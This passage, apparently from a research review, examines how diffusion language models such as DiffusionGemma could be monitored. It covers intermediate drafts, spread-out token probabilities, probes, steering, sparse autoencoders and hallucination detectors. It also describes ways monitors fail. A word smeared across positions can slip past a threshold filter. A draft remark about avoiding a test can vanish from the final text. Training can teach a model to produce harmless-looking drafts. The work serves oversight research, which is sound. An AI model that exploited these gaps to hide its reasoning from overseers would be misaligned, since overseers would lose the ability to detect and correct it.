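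DiffusionGemma sometimes succeeds, often by writing the 3 first, working out the later terms, and changing the 3 to "Gold" once those terms have settled. Engels and colleagues call this intermediate-context reasoning because the model uses a token that appears only in the drafts. A token also disappeared in the squares example, but there the model was correcting a provisional answer, whereas here the 3 was the right number to calculate with.

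The replacement doesn't always work. In some runs "Gold" reached second or third place among the candidates but never overtook the 3. Engels and colleagues suspect lock-in, since the model had become confident of the 3 early on.

The paper describes the 3 as causally necessary for the later terms, but its evidence is the order in which the predictions appeared. A stronger test would suppress the 3 at that position in every draft and check whether the later terms went wrong. The model might still get them right by doing the sums internally.

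This example is also an easy one for a monitor, because the prompt states the rule and anyone who reads it can work out which digit "Gold" replaced. In an open-ended answer, no such rule would connect a finished word with the one it replaced. For instance, a draft of a program might contain a comment about avoiding a test, which the model then replaces with a description of what the code does. None of the published case studies involves misconduct of this kind, but the puzzle shows that a useful step can disappear from the text.

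### One word in several places

DiffusionGemma sometimes predicts that a word will appear before determining where. It gives the same token a fairly high probability at several neighbouring positions, which Engels and colleagues call token smearing. When they asked the model for a function that checks whether brackets are balanced, the word "bracket" was spread over much of the function's description before settling into its final positions. The line-break token was spread over even more positions.

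Smearing is common for punctuation and for keywords the answer is bound to contain, but less common when each token depends on the one before. Engels and colleagues saw no smearing when the model filled in a Collatz sequence, in which a simple rule turns each number into the next. The model couldn't predict more than one number ahead, so it had no later tokens to spread across positions.

A monitor that checks each position separately can miss a word whose probability is spread over several positions. Suppose "bleach" has a probability of 30% at position 14, 40% at position 15 and 25% at position 16. A filter that flags any token above 50% would miss it, but the three probabilities add up to 0.95, the expected number of times the word appears in that stretch. A monitor of drafts would therefore do better to add up a word's probability over nearby positions.

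### Two sentences at once

A whole passage can be spread out in the same way. In sequence smearing, the model's predictions contain two or more candidate texts at once. Engels and colleagues saw this in the squares example, where the position of every later word depended on whether the answer had one digit or two.

The drafts don't show which words belong together, because the model gives a separate distribution for each position. In this invented example, two warnings are equally likely:

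| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning A | Never | mix | bleach | with | ammonia | . | (padding) |
| Warning B | Do | not | mix | bleach | with | ammonia | . |

A monitor would see two tokens at each position, each with 50% probability. Choosing one at every position gives 2⁷ = 128 possible texts, of which only two are the model's candidates. For example, taking "Do" from warning B and the rest from warning A gives "Do mix bleach with ammonia." A monitor that assembled this sentence would raise an alarm about advice that neither candidate contains.

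The next draft could help the monitor work out which words belong together. If "Never" becomes certain at position 1 while "mix" becomes certain at position 2, the two probably belong to the same sentence. This soon becomes difficult when there are several alternatives and many positions change.

Engels and colleagues compare this ability to beam search, a method that develops several partial texts side by side. They find it somewhat concerning for anyone who wants to reconstruct how a model reached its answer. However, they saw the model use it only to settle spacing, and they found no convincing case of two complete texts with clearly different meanings. The palindrome experiment, in which two different sentences competed for the same block, comes closer.

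### Length before content

DiffusionGemma also shows roughly how long its answer will be before it has chosen most of the words. Engels and colleagues estimate the length after any step from pᵢ, the probability that the model gives to padding at position i:

E[L] = Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over all positions in the block

Each term is the probability that a position will contain text, so the sum is the expected number of positions with text. For a block of six positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, the estimate is

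1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 3.7 tokens

They asked for explanations of photosynthesis in different numbers of sentences. Each time, the estimate of the answer's length was close after one step and almost exact two steps later. This is an easy case because the request states how many sentences to write. The estimate also can't exceed the block size, so it won't show the full length of an answer that continues into the next block.

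A monitor might use an early estimate of the response's length as a weak clue. If a model usually refuses harmful requests in two sentences, an expected length of 200 tokens suggests that it is about to do something else. Nobody has tested this, and a long refusal or a short harmful answer would mislead the monitor.

All these phenomena come from case studies that Engels and colleagues selected because they were interesting. They observed several of the phenomena in more than one prompt, but they didn't measure how often any occurs, and they list frequency and triggers among the open questions. The examples show that DiffusionGemma can reason in these ways, but an operator can't use them to estimate how many answers are affected.

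### What drafts could add, and what they would cost

A diffusion model predicts the whole block again at every step, so an operator who records the drafts gets a history of each word. That history can show when an answer first appeared, what the alternatives were, and which other words were in place when it changed. Engels and colleagues think giving monitors the leading intermediate tokens might make diffusion models easier to monitor than similar autoregressive ones.

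The main cost is the length of what the monitor has to read. At DiffusionGemma's average of 12 steps per block, the totals in tokens are:

| What the monitor reads | One block | Sixteen blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text | 256 | 4,096 |
| Leading token at every position after every step | 3,072 | 49,152 |
| Eight candidates at every position after every step | 24,576 | 393,216 |

The last row leaves out the probabilities, which would add more. Engels and colleagues note that they haven't deployed a monitor in a real service and have probably missed other practical problems.

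An operator could save most of this by recording only what changed. In the "Gold" example, a single entry would record the position and the change from 3 to "Gold". But if the model switches from a two-digit to a one-digit answer, every later word moves by one position, and a simple log would list a change for each of them although the wording is the same. To avoid this, the software would first have to line up the two drafts, as programs for comparing documents do.

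Engels and colleagues suggest removing duplicates and tokens that resemble the finished text, but this could discard the evidence a monitor needs. Their measure of similarity may treat "Always" as close to "Never" (see the previous section). The filter would probably also remove the 3 from the number puzzle, since other digits appear nearby in the finished sequence. A safer filter might keep any token that the model was once confident about and later replaced, even if the replacement is similar.

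More text also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a monitor judges each text separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If it judged the sixteen finished blocks of each answer, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 15% of harmless answers. If it judged all 192 drafts, the figure could reach 85%. Successive drafts resemble each other, which would make the real figure lower, but the noise in them could also cause more errors.

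OpenAI tested a way to get more information from an autoregressive model that takes less compute. After the model had answered, researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning the model wrote in reply. This generally made monitoring easier, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. Follow-up questions may work less well for finding out what happened inside a diffusion block. DiffusionGemma keeps only the finished text, so when it answers a later question it no longer has the draft that contained the 3.

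An operator could instead store the drafts and read them only when something in the finished answer looks wrong. That would leave far fewer drafts to read, but it would miss problems that are visible only in the drafts. Also reading the drafts for a random sample of answers would give some idea of how often this happens.

Training may also reduce what the drafts reveal. The second stage of DiffusionGemma's training, which taught it to finish in fewer passes, cut the number of drafts per block to about a quarter. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI tries not to apply strong training pressure directly to the chain of thought, so that it stays informative. The same caution would apply to drafts, because a model penalised for alarming drafts might learn to produce harmless-looking ones without changing its behaviour.

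### Has anyone given a monitor the drafts?

No published study appears to have given a text-reading monitor a diffusion model's drafts and measured whether it performed better. Engels and colleagues proposed the experiment but didn't run it. The nearest work is *D²-Monitor* (2026), which classifies prompts as safe or unsafe using a diffusion model's hidden states across the denoising steps. It averages those states over all positions and doesn't use the drafts as text, so it can't show whether a language model would understand more by reading them.

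Researchers could answer this question with a few changes to the existing tests. They could give one monitor the finished text and another the same text plus the drafts, then compare the monitors' scores on answers that fit into a single block. A third monitor could receive drafts from an unrelated run, to check whether any effect came only from the extra length.

They would need to look at sensitivity and specificity separately. The monitor in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90, for a score of 0.675. If the drafts raised its sensitivity to 0.85 but lowered its specificity to 0.75, it would catch four more of the 40 cases of cheating, but its score would fall to about 0.64.

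## Do probes, steering and sparse autoencoders still work?

Some monitors read a model's activations, the vectors that the network computes at every layer and position, instead of its text. Researchers used autoregressive models to develop the main tools for reading and changing activations. Tools fitted to Gemma 4 mostly still work on DiffusionGemma without retraining. Researchers have fitted new tools to masked models such as LLaDA and Dream. These new tools can detect faulty code, but attempts to use them to correct it have failed.

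### What each tool does

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector at every position. The tools below all work on this vector, written here as x.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind takes the average activation for texts that have a property and subtracts the average for texts that lack it. The result is a direction, and the further a new activation lies along it, the more likely its text has the property.

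**Steering** adds a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model runs. If a direction separates happy texts from sad ones, adding it should make the output happier. Unlike probing, which shows whether information is present in the activations, steering shows whether changing them alters the output.

A **lens** translates an activation into words. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and sends the activation straight to the model's output stage:

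softmax(W · norm(x))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This works only if the middle layers represent words much as the last layer does. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens instead multiplies x by a matrix that describes how a small change at this layer affects the last layer, averaged over a lot of ordinary text.

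A **sparse autoencoder** breaks an activation down into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. An encoder converts x into a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(A · x + a), x̂ = B · f + b

A researcher can then inspect a single feature, or steer the model by strengthening it.

### Which activation to read

In an autoregressive model, each token has one activation per layer, and later text can't change it. In a diffusion model, each position has a new activation per layer at every denoising step, and at any step the position may hold a blank, a random token or an accepted token.

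A token's activation can change even after the token becomes final. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked sparse features in Dream while it solved 800 mathematics problems. When the sampler first filled the positions where the model was most confident, features in the deep layers kept changing at positions already filled, because new text around those positions could still affect them. A probe may therefore give the same word a different score a few steps later.

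The best step also depends on the property. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) measured when features for topic, sentiment and style emerged in four diffusion models. In MDLM, a masked model with 124 million parameters, half of the topic signal had emerged by step 22 of about 1,000, and half of the sentiment signal by step 232. A sentiment probe at step 100 would miss most of the sentiment signal. In Dream, all three signals emerged in the last quarter of the run.

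Probes can also predict from a diffusion model's activations how far denoising has progressed. If a researcher's harmful examples came mostly from late steps and the harmless ones from early steps, a probe could separate them by progress alone and mislead the researcher. Comparing examples from the same step would avoid this problem.

A simpler option for DiffusionGemma would be to probe the activations from its left-to-right pass over each finished block. These activations no longer change. The operator would get one per token and layer, as with Gemma 4, but could not detect a problem until the block was complete.

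### Moving probes and steering from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

The study that included the letter and palindrome tests also checked whether tools fitted to Gemma 4 work on DiffusionGemma. It first compared the two models' activations on the same texts. The similarity fell from layer to layer, and both the retraining and the switch to bidirectional attention contributed.

They then trained probes on Gemma 4 for 56 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a text is clickbait. Most probes had up to 1,024 training examples. They tested each probe on 256 other examples and scored it by AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for the jailbreak signals (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probes largely kept their performance on DiffusionGemma, and on one pair of clickbait examples the scores were nearly identical in the two models.

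Probes can still work after activations shift a lot, because each probe uses a single direction and ignores the rest of the activation. Suppose activations had only two numbers and a probe used only the first. If a text's activation was (2, 1) in Gemma 4 and (2, −3) in DiffusionGemma, the cosine similarity between the two would be 0.12, where 1 means they point the same way. The probe would give the text a score of 2 in both models.

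AUC measures only how well a probe ranks examples. If retraining added the same amount to every score, the AUC would not change, but an alarm with a threshold chosen on Gemma 4 would go off too often or too rarely. An operator who reuses a probe should therefore choose a new threshold using data from DiffusionGemma.

New probes trained on DiffusionGemma with bidirectional attention had a somewhat higher AUC. This may be because bidirectional attention makes concepts easier to separate, or because DiffusionGemma has had more training than Gemma 4.

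Steering directions computed from Gemma 4 largely worked on DiffusionGemma too. For example, a happiness direction fitted to Gemma 4 steered both models. The experimenters computed directions for 11 concepts from one model's activations and applied them to the other's. They added each direction at layers 9 to 19 over the last 80% of the prompt in one run, and subtracted it in another. A judge who didn't know which output was which then picked the one steered towards the concept, so guessing would succeed half the time.

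The probes read complete texts and the steering changed the prompt, so these tests don't show whether a probe from Gemma 4 would work on an early draft full of random tokens.

### Lenses and words that appear later

Researchers fitted separate Jacobian lenses to Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma and tried each lens on both models. Each test had an expected intermediate concept, such as the rhyme word needed for the next line of a poem. The researchers counted how often that concept appeared among the lens's top 20 tokens across layers and positions. Each lens mostly worked on the other model too, and in one poem the rhyme word appeared in the lens output a line in advance.

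DiffusionGemma also represented words at positions to the left of where they appeared. In some problems that apply an operation to a number or letter, the lens's top five tokens at a position to the left of that number or letter included it. DiffusionGemma can read later words because its attention is bidirectional, while an autoregressive model can only represent guesses about them. A monitor that uses a lens to locate a suspicious word could therefore point to the wrong part of the text.

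Engels and colleagues had less success with the logit lens. It worked on the predictions that DiffusionGemma passes between denoising steps, reducing each vector to a few tokens, but they struggled to get it to work well on the intermediate layers. They list the reason as an open question.

Diffusion may not be the cause, because the logit lens also fails on some autoregressive models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and doesn't work at all on BLOOM and OPT. Zhou and colleagues did use a version of it on masked diffusion models to help choose which layers to study. The Jacobian lens found expected concepts in DiffusionGemma, so the middle layers probably contain readable information that the logit lens can't decode.

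Engels and colleagues suggest trying the tuned lens, but it is trained to match the model's final output, which is a drawback for monitoring. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it tends to skip to the final answer when a model is working through unwritten intermediate steps, the ones that matter most for monitoring. The Jacobian lens has revealed words such as "secretly" and "trick" inside a model trained to write malicious code. The DiffusionGemma tests didn't include a model with such a hidden aim.

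### Sparse autoencoders for masked models

A developer training a sparse autoencoder for a masked model has to decide whether it should learn from blank positions or filled ones. Wang and colleagues tried both. They masked random parts of ordinary texts, ran the model once on each and minimised the average of this loss over the chosen positions:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets how strongly the loss discourages using many features. Their autoencoders also limited the number of active features directly by keeping only the strongest at each position.

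They trained autoencoders with about 16,000 features at six layers of Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. For comparison, they did the same for two autoregressive models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

One measure of an autoencoder's quality is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared length of the original vector. If an autoencoder rebuilt (3, 4) as (3, 3), the squared error would be 1 and the squared length 25, so the explained variance would be 0.96. Explained variance rose with the number of features allowed to be active, and deep layers needed more active features than shallow layers did to reach the same level.

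A second test replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions of them and measures how much better or worse the model's predictions become. In the autoregressive models, the replacement usually made predictions worse. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, it made them slightly better when the autoencoder had few active features. A perfect copy would leave the predictions unchanged, so even an improvement is a sign that the autoencoder has altered the computation, and doesn't mean that it describes the model more accurately.

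To check whether features have a clear meaning, the researchers had a language model describe the texts that activate each feature. A second model then used the description to predict which of 14 new texts would activate the feature. These predictions were 93% accurate for a feature described as "Internet of Things" but only 29% accurate for one described as the letter "e", so a plausible description doesn't guarantee that the feature tracks what is described.

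Developers usually train a base model first and then teach it to follow instructions. Sparse autoencoders fitted to Dream's base version worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as those fitted directly to it, except at layer 27, the deepest layer tested. An operator could reuse most of the autoencoders after an update, but would need to recheck the one at the deepest layer.

### Steering at every denoising step

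Wang and colleagues steered with single features and scored the results as

S = C + 0.3 · P

C measures how much more strongly the text expressed the intended concept. P is the relative drop in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability, so disfluent writing lowers the score. The table shows the average scores for Dream and for Qwen2.5.

| Layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream, autoencoder trained on filled positions | Dream, autoencoder trained on blanks |
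|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Steering was usually more effective on Dream, and by far the most effective at layer 27. Autoencoders trained on the base model stopped transferring to the instruction-tuned model at that layer, so steering there requires refitting the autoencoder.

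The comparison favours the diffusion model in one respect, because Dream was steered at every position in each of 30 steps, whereas Qwen2.5 was steered in a single left-to-right pass. The researchers tried the same range of strengths on both models, but this doesn't equalise the total steering.

Bad text can also get a good perplexity score. Zhou and colleagues found that strong steering made LLaDA repeat itself, which lowered its perplexity. The scores that Wang and colleagues report for LLaDA may therefore overstate the quality of its steered text. On Dream, perplexity agreed well with separate ratings of fluency.

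A constant push at every step wastes effort on steps where the property has already formed or hasn't begun to form. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a budget problem. If sₜ is the effect of a unit of steering at step t and cₜ determines how much it damages the text, the ideal strength at that step is proportional to

sₜ / cₜ

Suppose steering with a given strength does the same damage at each of four steps, but its effects on the text are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The ideal schedule steers three times as hard at the first step as at the second, then stops. It changes the text about 1.6 times as much as steering equally hard at every step, for the same total damage. Nobody can observe sₜ and cₜ directly, so the researchers estimate the schedule from how quickly the relevant features grow.

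On MDLM, constant and adaptive steering both produced text that a classifier judged to have the intended topic, sentiment or style, with about 89% average confidence. Perplexity rose from 46 without steering to 86 with constant steering, but only to 60 with adaptive steering. On Dream, adaptive steering reached 99% confidence, but fluency fell from 3.75 to 2.21 on a five-point scale.

### Detecting faulty code without being able to repair it

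Correct code is harder to probe for than a cheerful tone. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six diffusion code models to predict whether a program would pass its tests. They compared only attempts at the same problem, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising which problems were hard. The best AUC for each model ranged from about 0.68 for Stable-DiffCoder to 0.82 for LLaDA-flash, which has around 102 billion parameters.

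The probes detect more than style. When researchers made small edits to programs, such as changing "<" to "<=", a probe on DiffuCoder-7B still separated working versions from broken ones, with an AUC of 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.69 on another.

However, an operator can get nearly the same information from the model's own probabilities. In a separate comparison on DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and the average entropy of the output tokens scored 0.838. The comparison covers only 95 attempts at 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. They also picked the best layer using the same data they scored the probe on, which tends to inflate the probe's score. On Qwen2.5-Coder, an autoregressive model, confidence scored slightly higher than the probe (0.703 against 0.677).

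In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) found a clearer advantage for probes. They tested LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on four tasks and read the activations at seven points during 128 denoising steps.

| Task | AUC in the first pass | Best AUC later |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data (JSON) | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
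| Code (MBPP) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

The probes classified answers as correct or incorrect 5 to 20 percentage points more accurately than the best simple confidence measure. On science questions, the probe for LLaDA was 79.6% accurate, but labeling every answer correct would have been 78.2% accurate.

The two studies' findings on confidence differ partly because they address different questions. Chiu and Liu compared answers to different problems, so their probes could use the difficulty of the prompt. Difficulty seems to explain most of the signal in the first pass, since a probe on Qwen2.5-7B that used only the prompt did about as well on most tasks. When Chiu and Liu used the early signal to choose among five attempts at each JSON problem, accuracy didn't improve. They also measured confidence differently, averaging over positions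 that were still blank, while Miglani and colleagues used the tokens in the last step.

A probe may therefore help an operator decide which requests need review. The model's own confidence takes less compute and seems to work about as well as a probe for choosing among several attempts at the same request.

Miglani and colleagues also tried to improve DiffuCoder's code by steering the model along the probe's direction. Without steering, it solved 15 of 30 tasks. The "learned" direction comes from a separate optimisation that made the tokens of correct solutions more probable.

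| Direction added at every step | Solved when pushing forwards | Solved when pushing backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, all positions in the answer | 14 | 5 |
| Probe, blank positions only | 15 | 10 |
| Random, all positions in the answer | 15 | 14 |
| Learned, all positions in the answer | 5 | 15 |

Pushing towards "correct" didn't help, but pushing towards "incorrect" did much more harm than a random push, so the direction does affect the code. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of correctness is too coarse to guide a repair. One program may need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm, and the probe's direction averages over both. Later layers might also counteract the change.

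Adding random noise to DiffuCoder's activations lowered the probe's AUC, while the share of programs that passed stayed fairly stable. The probe's signal is therefore more fragile than the model's ability to write code, so a monitor may fail while the output still looks normal.

### Converted models and models trained from scratch

Interpretability tools are more likely to transfer to a diffusion model if its developers started from an autoregressive one. DiffusionGemma and Dream began as autoregressive models (Qwen2.5 in Dream's case), but LLaDA didn't.

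| Study | Converted from an autoregressive model | Trained as a diffusion model | Were the tools refitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal tests on DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma | – | no, tools from Gemma 4 also worked |
| Wang and colleagues | Dream | LLaDA | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Dream | LLaDA, MDLM, SEDD | yes |
| Chiu and Liu | Dream | LLaDA | yes |
| Miglani and colleagues | not separated | not separated | yes |

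Only the DiffusionGemma tests moved a tool from an autoregressive model to a diffusion model. Researchers have also fitted useful new tools to LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, including safety alarms that read its hidden states. But those results don't show that a probe trained on LLaMA-3 would work on LLaDA.

Dream, which was converted from Qwen2.5, seems to have kept some of that model's internal organisation. Chiu and Liu found that the best layers for predicting correctness were similar in the two models on mathematics, code and science questions. On JSON, however, Dream's best layer moved from the upper part of the network to layers 4–7 during denoising. A probe fixed at the original model's best layer may therefore miss the strongest signal, even in a converted model.

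Whether a model was trained from scratch doesn't alone determine how easily it can be steered. Zhou and colleagues added difference-of-averages directions and raised the classifier's average confidence from 31% to 96% on Dream, but only from 35% to 53% on LLaDA. On SEDD, a small model trained from scratch, the same method raised it from 33% to 97%. Researchers could test more directly whether Dream inherited its representations from Qwen2.5-7B by training probes on Qwen2.5-7B and applying them unchanged to Dream's drafts at several denoising steps.

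## Can factual errors be detected from the denoising trajectory?

A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, which researchers call hallucination. Guo and Tan, in *Lost in Diffusion*, compared diffusion models with autoregressive models matched for architecture, size and pretrained parameters, and found that the diffusion models hallucinated more. Checking every statement against an outside source is slow, and the source may not cover the subject, so researchers have built detectors that rely on the model's uncertainty. In a diffusion model, a detector can track how this uncertainty changes, because the model makes a new prediction for each position at every denoising step.

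### Token uncertainty in autoregressive models

A model that is making up an answer tends to spread its probability over several candidates. Suppose an autoregressive model names Sydney as the capital of Australia after giving Sydney a probability of 55% and Canberra 40%. The entropy at that word is at least 0.8, so a detector that averages entropy over the answer would score this answer higher than a confident one.

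Other detectors compare several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. If five of ten answers are Sydney and five are Canberra, the semantic entropy is 0.69. If all ten are Sydney, it is zero, even though the answer is wrong. EigenScore makes a similar comparison using the model's hidden states. Two other methods, CCS and TSV, look for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones.

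Some of these methods require a lot of computation on a diffusion model. A masked model doesn't calculate a text's probability word by word from left to right, so the software has to estimate it by masking the text in many different ways, typically at least 128. Sampling ten answers also requires ten full denoising runs. *TraceDet* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that semantic entropy took 801 seconds on 100 questions, while its own detector, which needs only one run, took 148 seconds.

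These methods also ignore how the model reached its answer. Chang and colleagues found three patterns in false answers from LLaDA and Dream:

| Pattern | Question | Answers in the drafts | Finished answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false answers alternate | Is Professor A. Selvanathan's university public or private? | public, then private | private | public |
| The model guesses | Which short actor stars in *Life's Too Short*? | Hugh Mack, then "Tom F" | Tom Hardy | Warwick Davis |
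| The error persists | What was the US capital between 1785 and 1790? | Philadelphia throughout | Philadelphia | New York |

A detector that saw only the finished text would miss that the model had the right answer to the first question and lost it.

### The uncertainty matrix

The detectors below start from a table whose entry in row i and column t is the entropy of the model's prediction for position i at denoising step t.

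Here are two invented matrices for a masked model that fills in one token per step. In the first run, the model answers "It is Canberra." and its uncertainty falls steadily.

| Token | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Canberra | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| . | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the second run, the model nearly settles on Canberra at step 2, wavers at step 3 and ends with "It is Sydney."

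| Token | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sydney | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| . | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last columns are identical, so a detector that used only the final step couldn't tell the two answers apart. The difference is in the third row, where the entropy rises from 0.3 to 0.9 before it falls.

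Real matrices are much larger. A run of 128 steps over 128 positions produces 16,384 entropies, most of them for padding or for words unrelated to the facts. The four detectors differ mainly in how they reduce the entropies to a single score.

### TraceDet: selecting the informative steps

TraceDet assumes that only some steps contain evidence of an error. A small transformer reads the matrix of entropies and gives each step a probability of being kept. TraceDet then averages the entropies over the kept steps, and a second network uses the result to estimate the probability that the answer is false. TraceDet needs only the entropies, unlike the correctness probes for code described earlier, which read activations.

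Nobody labels which steps matter. The training data show only whether each finished answer was true, and a penalty discourages the system from keeping everything. For each step, the penalty is

p ln(p / τ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − τ))

where τ is the share of steps the designer wants to keep. With τ at 0.2, a step with p = 0.2 costs nothing and one with p = 0.9 costs about 1.15. Training therefore raises p only where the step improves the classification enough to outweigh the penalty. In the Sydney example, step 3 would be worth keeping. TraceDet worked best when τ was between 0.2 and 0.3.

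Chang and colleagues tested it on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B with three question sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, HotpotQA requires the model to combine several facts, and CommonsenseQA is multiple-choice. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, labeled the open-ended answers as correct or incorrect. Its labels matched human judgments on 90% of TriviaQA answers and 84% of HotpotQA answers, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

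AUROC (the AUC of earlier sections) measures how well the detector ranks false answers above true ones, and guessing gives 50%. TraceDet's average AUROC was 72.0% on LLaDA and 80.8% on Dream. A version that kept every step reached 69.1% and 78.4%, while averaging all the entropies gave 62.8% and 65.3%. Most of the improvement over averaging the entropies therefore came from training a classifier on the trajectory, and selecting steps added only two to three points.

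### DynHD: comparing the trajectory with an expected one

*DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) first removes padding, which would dilute the average entropy. If a four-word answer is in a block of 128 positions, and one word has an entropy of 0.9 while every other position has zero, the average is 0.007 over the block but 0.225 over the four words. DynHD then summarises each step with three numbers: the average entropy, the highest entropy and the average of the few highest.

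Uncertainty normally falls in a way that depends on the question, so DynHD compares each answer's numbers with a prediction. One network, which Qian and colleagues train only on true answers, takes the question and predicts how the three numbers should change from step to step. A second network receives the observed numbers, the predicted numbers and the change between consecutive steps, and learns how much weight to give each step.

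Two additional training terms concern specific warning signs. One measures the total distance from the predicted path, which is large when uncertainty stays high late in the run. The other measures rebounds, meaning increases in uncertainty. For a single series of numbers a₁, a₂, … in the order the model produces them, and leaving out the learned weights, the rebound score is

Σ max(0, aₜ₊₁ − aₜ)²

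The highest entropy in the Canberra matrix only falls, so its rebound score is 0. In the Sydney matrix it rises once by 0.6, which gives a score of 0.36.

DynHD's AUROC averaged 84.2% on LLaDA and 84.3% on Dream. Removing the padding helped far more than the rebound term did. For LLaDA on TriviaQA with 128 steps, AUROC fell from 86.6% to 74.8% when Qian and colleagues left the padding in, but only to 85.2% when they dropped the rebound term.

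### DeMTS: keeping both dimensions

TraceDet discards steps, and DynHD reduces all positions to three numbers. In *DeMTS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that both methods lose information about how positions affect one another. In some false answers, uncertainty falls for most words but stays high for a few. In others, an unstable word disrupts the words that depend on it. DeMTS therefore treats the matrix as a multivariate time series, like hourly readings from a set of weather stations.

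Position 3 may hold a name in one answer and a preposition in the next, so DeMTS learns to sort positions into 32 or 48 groups, using their uncertainty, their place in the text and the diffusion model's internal vectors for them. It then applies attention across the groups at each denoising step, and this attention has more influence in later steps. It also applies attention across the steps within each group. When Zhang and colleagues used raw positions instead of groups, the average AUROC on LLaDA fell from 87.3% to 79.8%.

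DeMTS also rescales the entropies within each step, subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes the general decline in uncertainty during denoising, but it can also hide how uncertain the model is. At step 3 of the invented matrices, the city is the only uncertain word in both answers, and rescaling turns its entropies of 0.3 and 0.9 into the same value, 1.73. Distinguishing these two cases would require other information, such as the internal vectors. An operator who can see only probabilities couldn't run DeMTS as published, because it uses those vectors.

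### TRE: a formula without training

Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use a fixed formula. It counts each token's entropy once, at the step when the sampler fills the position, and gives later steps more weight:

TRE = Σ (t / T) · (entropy of the tokens filled at step t), for t = 1 to T

Suppose the sampler fills the invented answers in order of confidence: the full stop, "is", "It" and finally the city. Both answers then score

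0.25 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.75 · 0.0 + 1 · 0.1 = 0.2

TRE does not capture the temporary uncertainty in the Sydney answer because entropy had fallen again by the time the model filled in the city. If entropy had still been 0.9 at that step, the score would have been 1.0.

Even so, TRE averaged 82.7% on LLaDA and 81.1% on Dream. Its weights contribute little, since making them equal only lowered the score for LLaDA on TriviaQA from 82.2% to 81.1%. The choice of tokens seems to matter more, since the average entropy of all positions in the last 30% of steps reached only 64.0% on the same questions.

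TRE is a sum, so an answer with more uncertain words gets a higher score even if no single word is more uncertain. TRE may therefore partly reflect answer length when lengths vary widely. Weng and colleagues defend the sum by arguing that the amount of uncertain content also affects the risk of error.

### How the detectors compare

The table gives AUROC in per cent for runs of 128 steps. EigenScore had the best average among the detectors made for autoregressive models.

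| Detector | Trained on labelled answers? | LLaDA: TriviaQA | LLaDA: HotpotQA | LLaDA: CommonsenseQA | Dream: TriviaQA | Dream: HotpotQA | Dream: CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | no | 68.9 | 57.6 | 44.1 | 73.7 | 62.7 | 51.4 |
| EigenScore | no | 69.2 | 64.7 | 58.5 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 76.9 |
| TraceDet | yes | 73.9 | 66.1 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 84.7 |
| TRE | no | 82.2 | 85.6 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
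| DynHD | yes | 86.6 | 84.3 | 81.5 | 87.2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| DeMTS | yes | 89.1 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 88.9 | 84.6 | 87.9 |

All four trajectory detectors beat the older methods on average. Labelled training data can't fully explain this, because TRE requires no training and leads EigenScore by 11 to 20 points on average. Training one classifier on the whole matrix and another on only its last column, using the same labels, would test more directly what the history adds.

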